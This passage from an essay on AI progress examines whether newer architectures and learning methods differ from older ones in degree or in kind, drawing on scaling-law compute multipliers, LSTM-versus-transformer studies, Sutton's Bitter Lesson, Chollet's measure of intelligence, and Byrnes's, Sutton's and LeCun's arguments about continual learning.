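Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the multiplier more carefully, letting it vary with compute. If the older method needs compute C to reach some result and the newer one needs only C/f(C), the multiplier at that point is f(C). They also cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although such models cost much more to run.

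Anyone who sums up an architecture as a single multiplier assumes that the difference is one of degree, which more compute would close. In his example, Amodei also assumes that the multiplier is the same at every compute budget. Whether either assumption is right depends on how the two methods improve with more compute.

### Three ways in which loss curves can differ

Researchers usually track that improvement with the loss, which is the penalty −log *p* from pre-training, averaged over many tokens. As compute grows, the loss tends to follow a simple curve:

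L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

- C is the training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.
- A sets how far above the floor the curve lies.
- a, the exponent, sets how steeply the curve falls towards the floor.

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor. Exponents are small in practice, so the curves are very flat. If a is 0.05, halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. For the same reason, a small improvement in loss can correspond to a large compute multiplier. The next three examples illustrate this with invented numbers.

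Suppose two methods have the same floor and the same exponent of 0.05, but A is 1.1 times as large for the older method. Setting the two losses equal shows that the older method needs 1.1^(1/0.05) = 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as much compute to match the newer one. The scale cancels out, so this multiplier is the same at every scale. Amodei's example describes this situation, which is a difference in degree.

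Suppose the floors are equal but the exponent is 0.06 for the newer method and 0.05 for the older one. To match a newer model trained with compute C, the older method needs compute proportional to C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The multiplier therefore grows in proportion to C^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in the newer method's compute. The two curves also cross, and below that point the newer method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only on small models might abandon it.

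In the last example, the exponents are equal, but the older method's loss has a floor of 1.9 and the newer method's has a floor of 1.8. Once the newer method's loss falls below 1.9, the older one can't match it with any amount of compute, so on this measure the difference is one of kind. A program that predicts each word from only the word before it has a floor of this sort. After it has learned how often each word follows each other word, more text and compute can't help, because the information it needs is in words further back.

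The table gives the multiplier at several scales. The values in the middle column hold if the two methods are equal at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and those in the last column hold if A = 20 and a = 0.05 for both methods.

| Newer method's compute (FLOP) | Same floor and exponent | Newer method has a larger exponent | Newer method has a lower floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 6.7 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.7 | 100 | 6.4 |
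| 10³⁰ | 6.7 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 6.7 | 100,000 | about 1 million |
| 10⁴⁷ | 6.7 | about 2.5 million | no amount is enough |

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, puts the largest training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Near that scale, the method with the higher floor looks no worse than one with an ordinary constant handicap, so a difference in kind could look like a modest multiplier in every experiment that anyone can afford. A difference in degree can also look like a difference in kind. With the larger exponent, the older method would need 10³³ FLOP to match a newer model at 10³⁰. No practical amount of compute would let the older method catch up, even though the two have the same floor.

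Even a perfectly measured loss curve would not measure generality, because loss is an average. Suppose some ability matters for only one token in a thousand. A model with the ability predicts those tokens perfectly, while a model without it gives them a probability of less than 1%, for a loss of about 5 on each. Their average losses then differ by only 0.005. If the reducible loss is about 1 and the scaling exponent is 0.05, the model without the ability can reach the same average loss with about 10% more compute by getting slightly better at predicting everything else, while still lacking the ability.

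### From the LSTM to the transformer

Researchers have studied the move from the long short-term memory network (LSTM) to the transformer more closely in this way than any other change of architecture. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time and stores information about them in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses attention to access earlier tokens directly.

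Early work on scaling gave people good reason to think that design was secondary. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell smoothly with size, data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Given the exponent of 0.050 they measured for compute, reducing loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute.

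Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text. The LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the start of a passage, but did worse on later tokens, where the models had more earlier text to use. The comparison was by parameter count, so it did not give a compute multiplier, but it does show that an average over all tokens can hide where an architecture is weak.

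Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) quantified the transformer's advantage in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They estimated that the transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

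The form of Ho and colleagues' equation limited what they could find. In their main equation, the transformer could lower the loss by a fixed proportion but could not change the exponents, which comes close to assuming a constant multiplier. They also left out the floor on the loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it. They tried versions with exponents that changed over time, but these fitted about equally well, so the data could not settle whether new methods had shifted the curve or made it steeper. They warned that the benefit of an innovation may depend on scale, and that LSTMs can be more efficient for small models.

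Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training both architectures on the same web text, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They measured an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With those exponents, this multiplier grows tenfold for roughly every 400-fold rise in the transformer's compute. They extrapolated a multiplier of about 77 for 2017 compute budgets and, for an early style of transformer, 352 for 2023 budgets.

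Most later changes to the transformer had little effect on the exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four standard improvements made since 2017, it moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. The gains from such changes also did not simply multiply together. At small scale, the separate gains on the way from the LSTM to a modern transformer implied a combined multiplier of 21.7, but the measured figure was 7.9.

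Their results weakly favour a steeper curve over a lower floor. When they fitted a floor for each architecture separately, each was close to 1.9, so they used 1.9 throughout. But in models this small, a modest difference between floors would be very hard to detect. The extrapolations are also fragile. In the main estimate, all the improvements up to 2023 combined were equivalent to multiplying compute by 3,360. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves that figure to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. There has been little research on how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap.

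If the two fitted curves continued to 10²⁶ FLOP, the multiplier would be around 100,000, and an LSTM would need about 10³¹ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²⁶. The exact figure is very uncertain, but the same measurements can support both readings. Over the range of the experiments, a few dozen times more compute would make up for the older architecture, so the difference is one of degree. At the scale of the largest current models, no practical amount of compute would make up for it, which supports reading the difference as one of kind.

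A growing multiplier can also make one change of architecture look like years of steady progress. Byrnes imagines that the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018, and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Someone using the LSTM as a baseline would then record a further tenfold gain from better algorithms, even if developers had only trained bigger transformers in between. Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

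That calculation treats the mixture-of-experts design as a constant multiplier of 2. Forethought cites two studies that found larger multipliers, about 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and about 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the multiplier rose with compute. If they are right, the multiplier depends on scale even for changes within the transformer family, so it means very little unless the scale is stated.

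### Architectures since the transformer

Many newer architectures match the transformer, and some do slightly better, but the gaps in published comparisons are far smaller than the one between the transformer and the LSTM. One of the newer architectures, a redesigned LSTM called xLSTM, needs computation that grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a transformer in 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget. xLSTM's developers ran the comparison, and the transformer they used followed the 2023 design of Llama 2.

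Their explanation of the result supports reading the difference as one of degree. The best xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line relating size to loss. For a given amount of compute, the best xLSTM was larger, because it uses less compute to process the text and so can have more parameters. On this account, the newer architecture does better because it needs less compute, and a transformer with more compute would do just as well.

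Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent ones, and trained the result in nearly the same way as the original. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.5. It needed 49% fewer, a multiplier of about 2, to match the transformer's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. At the end of pre-training it was ahead in mathematics but behind in programming, so a multiplier based on programming would have been less than 1. A further stage of training removed that deficit. On a test of very long texts, the finished hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9.

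These results do not fit the claim that new architectures only ever equal the transformer, and they show that the multiplier between two models can differ by ability. Merrill and colleagues also argue that a hybrid can do some computations that neither attention nor this type of recurrence can do alone, which would be a difference in kind.

Researchers who report multipliers rarely look for such a difference. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), a typical example, proposes a change to the connections between a transformer's layers and reports that the standard design needs 1.58 times the compute to reach the same loss, averaged over four scales. The fitted curves have separate values of A and the exponent for each method, but they share a floor of 0.72 because the floor is meant to represent how unpredictable the text itself is, which does not depend on the model. But a model that cannot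 use some of the information in a text has a higher floor, and a fit with a shared floor cannot reveal this.

Some of Byrnes's critics argue that because several quite different newer architectures reach about the same loss, something other than architecture must be limiting them all, and most gains must come from scale. It is plausible that the limit lies outside the architecture, but it does not follow that most gains come from scale. These designs also share a learning algorithm, next-token prediction on human text. The limit could come from that algorithm, and if so, more compute would not remove it.

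Byrnes himself accepts that most multipliers within the current paradigm are small. He guesses that better architectures and training methods have improved efficiency by perhaps ten times since 2018, excluding the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best that one approach can do. He sees a paradigm shift as an attempt to do something different, so the size of past multipliers is little evidence of what it might bring. He also lists changes that he thinks no efficiency figure can capture, such as training on human feedback and the ability to take in images, which a text-only model would not gain from longer training.

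### The Bitter Lesson

Many researchers have a historical reason for giving little credit to design. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. In chess, researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion. Something similar happened later in Go. In speech recognition and computer vision, systems that learned from data overtook systems built on expert knowledge of speech sounds or of edges and shapes.

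Sutton thought the pattern kept repeating because hand-built knowledge satisfies the researcher and improves results at first, but progress eventually stalls while computing keeps getting cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from computation without limit. A reader who accepts this will suspect that any clever new architecture offers only a temporary advantage, which more compute will erase.

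Recent evidence supports part of this view. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in datasets was worth 12.0 times the compute, and the improvement in model designs only 3.7 times. They measured performance with fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and the choice of measure mattered. At the largest budget, one newer design scored worse on these tests than GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, although it had a lower loss on the same text. Patel and Han think noise in the tests may be responsible.

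But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. They compare the change to replacing a sailing boat with a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry thousands of tons. An experiment on small models would miss most of that benefit. The original LSTM had this kind of limitation because it had to process a text in order, whereas a transformer can train on all of the text's tokens at once.

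The Bitter Lesson therefore gives less support to the degree reading than it first seems to. Sutton was comparing methods that keep improving with compute and methods that stop, which on a loss curve is a difference in exponents or floors. A chess program that relied on a fixed list of human rules would not have kept improving, however much compute it had. His argument is a reason to discount designs that build in human knowledge, but it doesn't show that all general learning methods are equally good, and the transformer's success against the LSTM suggests that they are not. Sutton has also said he doubts whether language models fit his own lesson, because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

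### The convenience of a single scale

Forecasting habits also contribute. To predict when AI will reach some level, a forecaster needs a quantity that has risen fairly steadily and a reason to think it will keep rising. Effective compute is one such quantity. People build capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one score, for the same reason. A new architecture fits into such a forecast only if someone can express it as extra months or an extra factor of compute.

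The resulting numbers are less certain than their use suggests. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which ranged from about 1.1 to 300 times per year. The newsletter's author's best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50. He also admits that one of his own papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false.

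Byrnes has noticed a related habit among people who expect language models to lead to superintelligence. Many readily agree that important changes in algorithms might come first, but they answer other questions about the future of AI as if no such change will happen. This is partly excusable, since forecasters have plenty of data about existing methods and none about methods that nobody has invented. But leaving the possibility of such a change out of a forecast has the same effect as judging it impossible.

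### The first-step fallacy

The oldest objection to a single scale long predates language models. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. He said they assumed that their earliest programs were already on a continuum with full intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

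Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists four fallacies that lead to overconfident predictions, and the first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and described Watson, IBM's question-answering system, in similar terms. They later called GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a step towards general intelligence. Following Dreyfus, Mitchell says that the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum has always been common sense. She leaves open whether scaling would fail, noting that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

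Taller trees would let the monkey climb higher, and its height above the ground would accurately measure its progress, but no tree reaches the moon. A chart of loss against compute could mislead in the same way. A smooth curve shows that loss keeps falling as compute grows, but it doesn't show whether lower loss leads to general intelligence.

The analogy does not show which real systems resemble the monkey, and Mitchell's three examples differ greatly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the computer game *StarCraft*, and tasks with very little. But he thought GPT-3's few-shot learning made it a step towards general intelligence, and that it was a mistake to deny this. Given a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 could often do a task that nobody had specifically trained it for. Deep Blue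 could not do this, and making it faster would only have improved its chess.

Few-shot learning is a form of in-context learning, so it counts towards generality in the more demanding sense, as an ability to take up new tasks. There is some evidence that it improves with scale. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, models made better predictions when they had more of a passage to work from, and the improvement was steeper for larger models. The researchers suggested that larger models were getting better at recognising patterns quickly. The idea of a continuum therefore has some evidence behind it for this ability, which does seem to improve with extra compute. Ngo's reply leaves open how far this can go, since GPT-3 did not carry what it had picked up from a prompt into the next conversation.

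## Is the ability to learn different in kind from skill?

GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but it kept nothing once the conversation ended. Many writers who see a difference in kind between current AI and human intelligence place it in how a system learns rather than in any skill a test can score. They mainly argue that enough data can give a system almost any skill, so having one skill is poor evidence that the system could acquire another by itself.

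### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wrote that experimenters can "buy" as much skill as they like for a system by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, and that this hides how well the system copes with anything new.

People are right to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in a human player. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also have served for many other things. A chess program didn't get its skill that way, and Chollet attributes the intelligence behind its play to the researchers who wrote it. On this view, critics who say "that's not thinking" whenever a computer masters a game are not simply moving the goalposts. Chollet concludes that a task can show a machine to be intelligent only if the task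 is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

The two chess masters in the *Nature* commentary are equally skilled, but one learned in a year and the other took ten. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to deal with new problems.

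### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it had to generalise. He separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system meets examples of a task, gets feedback and keeps rewriting the skill program. The finished program must then handle new examples without the system's help. If the task is a video game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

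In simplified form, each task contributes:

value × expected [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the chosen scope.

- **Skill** is how well the finished program does on new examples.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant and new information that the system received in training, again as a share of the solution. A learner that needs the same lesson ten times accumulates more of it than one that needs the lesson once.
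- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing when someone has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Value** is how much people care about the task.
- **Expected** means averaged over the courses of training that the system might go through. Those that end without a solution add nothing.

Chollet measures all these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure of program length that Legg and Hutter used.

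Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar term. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns to label points on a line from two cases, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program stores both cases and copies the label of the nearer one. It labels −0.1 correctly because that point is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75, though the extra length wasn't needed to fit the two training cases.

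The next table uses invented numbers. All three systems reach the same skill at the same task, so an exam would rank them equal.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Starts with little, learns slowly | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Starts with little, learns fast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

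Block's conversation machine would score zero for the ability to learn, since it has nothing left to generalise. The written procedure for long multiplication would also score zero, but a child who works out how to carry digits by studying a few finished sums would get credit.

Chollet offers this definition as a guide for research, not as the one true definition, and he used it to design the ARC puzzles, which test learning from very few examples. The formula leaves out computing time, energy and risk, and no program can calculate it exactly. It also assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts afresh on each task, so it does not yet cover a lifetime of learning in which one subject helps with the next. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces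 to it.

The score is also a ratio, so systems differ on it by degree. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person is less efficient, but a developer with a thousand times as much data can still bring it to the same level of skill. The difference becomes one of kind only on tasks for which nobody can supply the data, such as those in a subject that doesn't exist yet. Chollet's argument shows that skill and the ability to learn are different properties, but showing that current AI lacks the ability to learn also requires establishing what it does when there are no more examples to train on.

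### Imitation and planning

In his interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes said that only two ways of making good decisions work in practice up to high levels of ability: imitation and what he calls consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their results. Consequentialism covers both reinforcement learning and planning. Someone who avoids a stove after burning a hand on it has learned by reinforcement, while someone who puts on oven mitts because they foresee that a hot pot will burn them has planned.

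His case against language models then goes as follows:

1. Pre-training turns predictions directly into actions. The model predicts the next token, and the prediction is its output. Byrnes thinks nothing in biology works this way. A person who copies a friend's words has to convert sounds into movements of their own larynx.
2. In any situation, therefore, the model tends to do what people in the training text did in similar ones.
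3. Post-training adds comparatively little. Supervised fine-tuning is more imitation. Reinforcement learning may give one verdict on a five-minute attempt, while pre-training supplies the right answer for every token.
4. Human ability rests on reinforcement learning and planning, which can work without an example of the right answer.
5. Both methods can succeed where people have left examples. In a field that nobody has invented there is no one to imitate.

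Byrnes takes a broad view of "similar". Olympiad mathematics problems are supposed to be original, but people have published tens of thousands of them, they draw on a limited set of techniques, and models can now work through almost any new one. He also accepts that most everyday software resembles code on the internet. He doubts that a model could cope as well with, say, a strange programming language that he had spent a year inventing and never published. He guesses that he would use it better than Claude Code would, though he is not sure.

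Shapira thought the appeal to similarity explained very little. Every mathematical proof chains together the same few rules of inference, so a system that has learned to reason as people do should be able to follow those rules into unfamiliar territory. Byrnes answered that models break down when new ideas rest on other new ideas and none of them are in the weights. He allowed that a model might come up with an important new concept from existing knowledge, but doubted that it could keep the concept, play with it for months and build on it. This argument is better than the one from similarity because it doesn't depend on how different from the training data something must be to count as new.

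Byrnes says his claim does not imply that language models will plateau or that they will fail at any particular job. A person and a model may both solve a problem, the person by figuring it out and the model because it already more or less had the skill. Byrnes concedes that this difference matters for understanding the model but hardly at all for what the model can do in the economy.

### Can a system learn how to learn by imitation?

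Human writing records a great deal of learning, so a good enough imitator might pick up learning along with everything else. In March 2026 Byrnes argued that it could not, at least not if its weights stay fixed after training. He asks the reader to imagine an experiment:

1. A deep Q-network, a type of program from 2013 that learns Atari games from the score, starts with random weights. It plays *Breakout* and improves over a million rounds.
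2. A transformer watches and learns to predict the next move.
3. Its trainers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making whatever move it predicts.
4. To carry on improving as the original did, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary activations alone, what happens inside a different network as that network's weights change over millions of steps.

Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, could imitate a deep Q-network's learning by eventually finding the network's own learning algorithm and running it. No real computer can carry out this method. Training a transformer searches only the computations that a transformer with fixed weights can perform, and Byrnes does not expect these to include another full-scale learning algorithm. He says the only practical way to know what such an algorithm will have learned after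 millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which is no longer imitation. Long chains of thought do not change his view.

He also gives a human example. A model may imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month in a way that would extend to years of work in a field absent from the training data.

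The fourth step is an unproven judgement about what fixed weights can do. Byrnes himself cites work showing that in-context learning can mimic a few steps of weight updates, so the dispute is about the limits of this mimicry. The experiment is also a stricter test than generality requires, because a transformer that learned *Breakout* well by its own method would copy the deep Q-network poorly but would still be a learner.

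Byrnes thinks much of the debate confuses knowledge with information. A model that forgets a user's favourite colour has lost information, and a database can fix that. Real continual learning, for him, means acquiring new ways to think about the world, each building on the last, including some that nobody has demonstrated. No set of notes would replace the twenty years a 15-year-old needs to become an expert at 35.

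To test the difference, Byrnes imagines a huge textbook on a science quite unlike anything in the training data. The whole book is put into a model's context window, and the model's weights stay fixed. He asks whether the model could understand, criticise and extend the field, and answers "absolutely not". This is a prediction, but an experimenter could check it, unlike most claims about understanding.

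### The sealed box

His other thought experiment also removes the textbook. Millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new data from outside. People were once in a comparable position. Byrnes told Liron Shapira that no angels dropped training data from heaven, yet people invented language, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy. He does not believe the models would keep creating knowledge and building on it in the same open-ended way. He offers the example in response to Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he thinks longer context windows cannot deliver.

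The comparison is uneven because the humans in the story replaced themselves every generation with new brains that learned from the beginning, while the models keep the weights they arrived with. The story also measures what a civilisation can do, rather than an individual. When Shapira asks people what a human could do in a typical year that AI could not, some suggest inventing general relativity. Hardly any human has done anything comparable, so that standard would place AI above nearly everyone.

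Byrnes calls the box an insane example that is useful for illustrating a deficiency, and he also offers smaller ones. A shop worker who packs enough bags develops a feel for what goes where. He expects that a fast language model given a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practise would still be bad at moving the body if nobody applied reinforcement learning. These cases are more useful than the box because they involve ordinary abilities and researchers could try them.

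### Sutton and LeCun

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, reached a similar view from reinforcement learning. In 2026 he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He dislikes even the term "continual learning" because he thinks learning that stops is the exception.

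At a conference in July 2026, Sutton argued that language models have no goals or rewards and so cannot judge whether what they do is any good, according to 金's (2026) report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*. This is accurate for pre-training but less so for current models, which also go through reinforcement learning. But the rewards normally stop when training does, and Sutton wants them to continue for as long as the agent runs.

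Sutton's proposed design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". The agent sets itself subproblems, learns a skill for solving each one, and plans in large jumps by combining the skills. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton admits nobody can build it yet and that AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years. His model is an infant playing with a toy. In an interview for *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he described how infants drop a thing once they can learn nothing more from it, and suggested giving agents an internal reward for their own progress in learning.

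Yann LeCun, who helped invent the convolutional networks behind much of computer vision, argues that the gap lies in knowledge of the physical world. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to predict the results of actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In Seoul that October, he granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours.

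Chollet's formula should count the teenager's some sixteen years of watching things move as well as the few hours of driving lessons. LeCun himself argues that a child takes in an enormous amount of data this way. With those years included, people look less efficient at learning than the driving example suggests, and what AI lacks may partly be the type of data rather than the way of learning.

Sutton and LeCun also disagree with each other. According to 胡, Sutton calls it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He thinks a world model should answer questions such as whether taking a job would make someone happy. Several eminent researchers think something is missing, which is a reason to take the idea seriously, but they differ on what it is, so their accounts cannot all be complete.

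### Learning inside the prompt

In Chollet's scheme, a language model with fixed weights looks like a skill program, the product of a learning process that has ended. Yet if a user pastes in the rules of an invented game, the model will try to play it. The model and its prompt then behave much like an intelligent system, with a state that changes with experience and produces new skill.

GPT-3 gained some ability to learn, as well as skill, from predicting text at large scale, without anyone programming that ability in. This is the best evidence against a clean separation between skill and the ability to learn, and it weakens any argument that imitation cannot produce learning at all.

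Byrnes replies that in-context learning has a limited range. Some researchers conjecture that it approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs hypotheses as evidence comes in. He points out that such a learner can do only as well as the hypotheses it can represent, and he thinks a truly new field lies far outside what a trained transformer can represent, however long its context.

Some researchers have tried to train networks to learn. In algorithm distillation, they train a transformer on records of other agents improving at tasks, hoping that it will improve at new tasks in the same way. Byrnes read three papers on this method and concluded that the central idea does not really work. In *Automating Continual Learning*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained networks that can modify themselves as they run, with a training objective that included good performance on both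 old and new tasks. The networks found their own learning algorithms, which overcame the usual tendency to forget old tasks while learning new ones.

That result counts against Byrnes's strongest claim, that no kind of training can teach a system to learn continually. It does not count against his narrower claim about imitation, because Irie and colleagues trained their networks directly for continual learning rather than to copy another learner. It also falls far short of showing that a network can master a new science.

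### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning rewards results and needs no example to copy, so it seems to supply what imitation lacks. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes the model more likely to use abilities it already had. Byrnes leans towards the second view because a model without this training often reaches the same answers within a thousand tries. He also told Liron Shapira about papers in which sampling the model's answers differently produced similar gains without reinforcement learning.

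The two views are closer than they sound. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a pre-trained model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the job about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, which in practice is never. If reinforcement learning on shorter jobs raises its success at each step to 99%, it will complete the whole job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The training has put the whole job within reach even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Giving the pre-trained model a thousand tries can show that it already had an ability only if the problem is short enough for it to solve occasionally.

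A more serious problem for the claim that reinforcement learning closes the gap is that it needs a way to judge results. A program can check a sum or run a test suite, and a proof checker can confirm every line of a proof. According to 金, Sutton cites AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, as evidence that machines can learn from experience and not only from people. But Go has a winner, and a formal proof is either valid or not. Byrnes points out that mathematicians built their subject long before anyone had a proof checker, going mostly by what made sense to them. Success at mathematics does not settle the harder question of how well a model can learn where results can't be judged easily and reliably.

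### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also write things down. Its harness can save notes from one session and supply them in the next, or search a large store of documents for relevant material. One reader of Byrnes's argument asked why this should not count as learning. If a system filled a database with a thousand new textbooks of its own and used them, it would be strange to say that it had learned nothing.

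*Real AGI*, a post from 2024, took a similar view of learning as a set of parts that engineers could add. It matched four kinds of human learning with existing techniques:

| Human learning | Nearest equivalent in a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Working memory | The context window |
| Memory of particular events | A searchable store of text |
| General knowledge and habits | Updates to the weights from experience |
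| Learning from reward | Reinforcement learning during use |

According to the post, each part should be fairly easy to add, and the parts should strengthen one another. A commenter objected that the connections between the parts would also have to be learned, and that learning them would be the bottleneck. Current agents have the first two parts, and the last two require changes to the weights.

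Notes clearly extend what a fixed model can do, but the model has to reread them each time, with only the understanding its weights already allow. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen observes in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that no context can hold an unlimited number of notes or documents. Better search would help a model handle more notes, but it would not help if understanding note 500 depended on having absorbed the previous 499, which is the situation Byrnes describes.

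### Changing the weights during use

The most direct remedy is to let the weights keep changing. For decades the main worry about this was catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network trains on a new task. Lampinen thinks researchers overestimated the problem because they mostly studied small networks. A language model goes through several stages of training on very different data, which could not work if each stage erased what the previous one had taught. Larger networks forget less, and so do pre-trained networks, with the advantage of pre-training growing with size. Even when performance on an old task collapses, the network often keeps the knowledge in its inner layers, and retraining the output layers restores the performance.

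Another problem is loss of plasticity, in which earlier training leaves a network less able to learn. Lampinen reports that standard techniques reduce this considerably. Sutton is more confident. According to Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he and his colleagues developed. The evidence on scale suggests that forgetting, at least, is a difference in degree.

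It is weaker evidence about cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Lampinen considers this the weakest point of current language models, which cannot reliably learn a new domain as efficiently as one would hope given their vast training. Experiments have often tested something much simpler. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on whether a model can add new categories to a classifier and still recognise the old ones. A model could do this perfectly even if learning one category never helped it learn another.

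Several methods move what a model has learned from a prompt into its weights. In context distillation, the model trains to give the same answers without a document as it gave with the document in its prompt. In February 2026 the company Sakana AI published a faster approach, Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to generate a small set of weight changes at once, so that the language model can take in new material without a round of fine-tuning. Byrnes finds the idea clever but says it falls short of continual learning, which by his definition would also have to let a model create new concepts and keep building on them.

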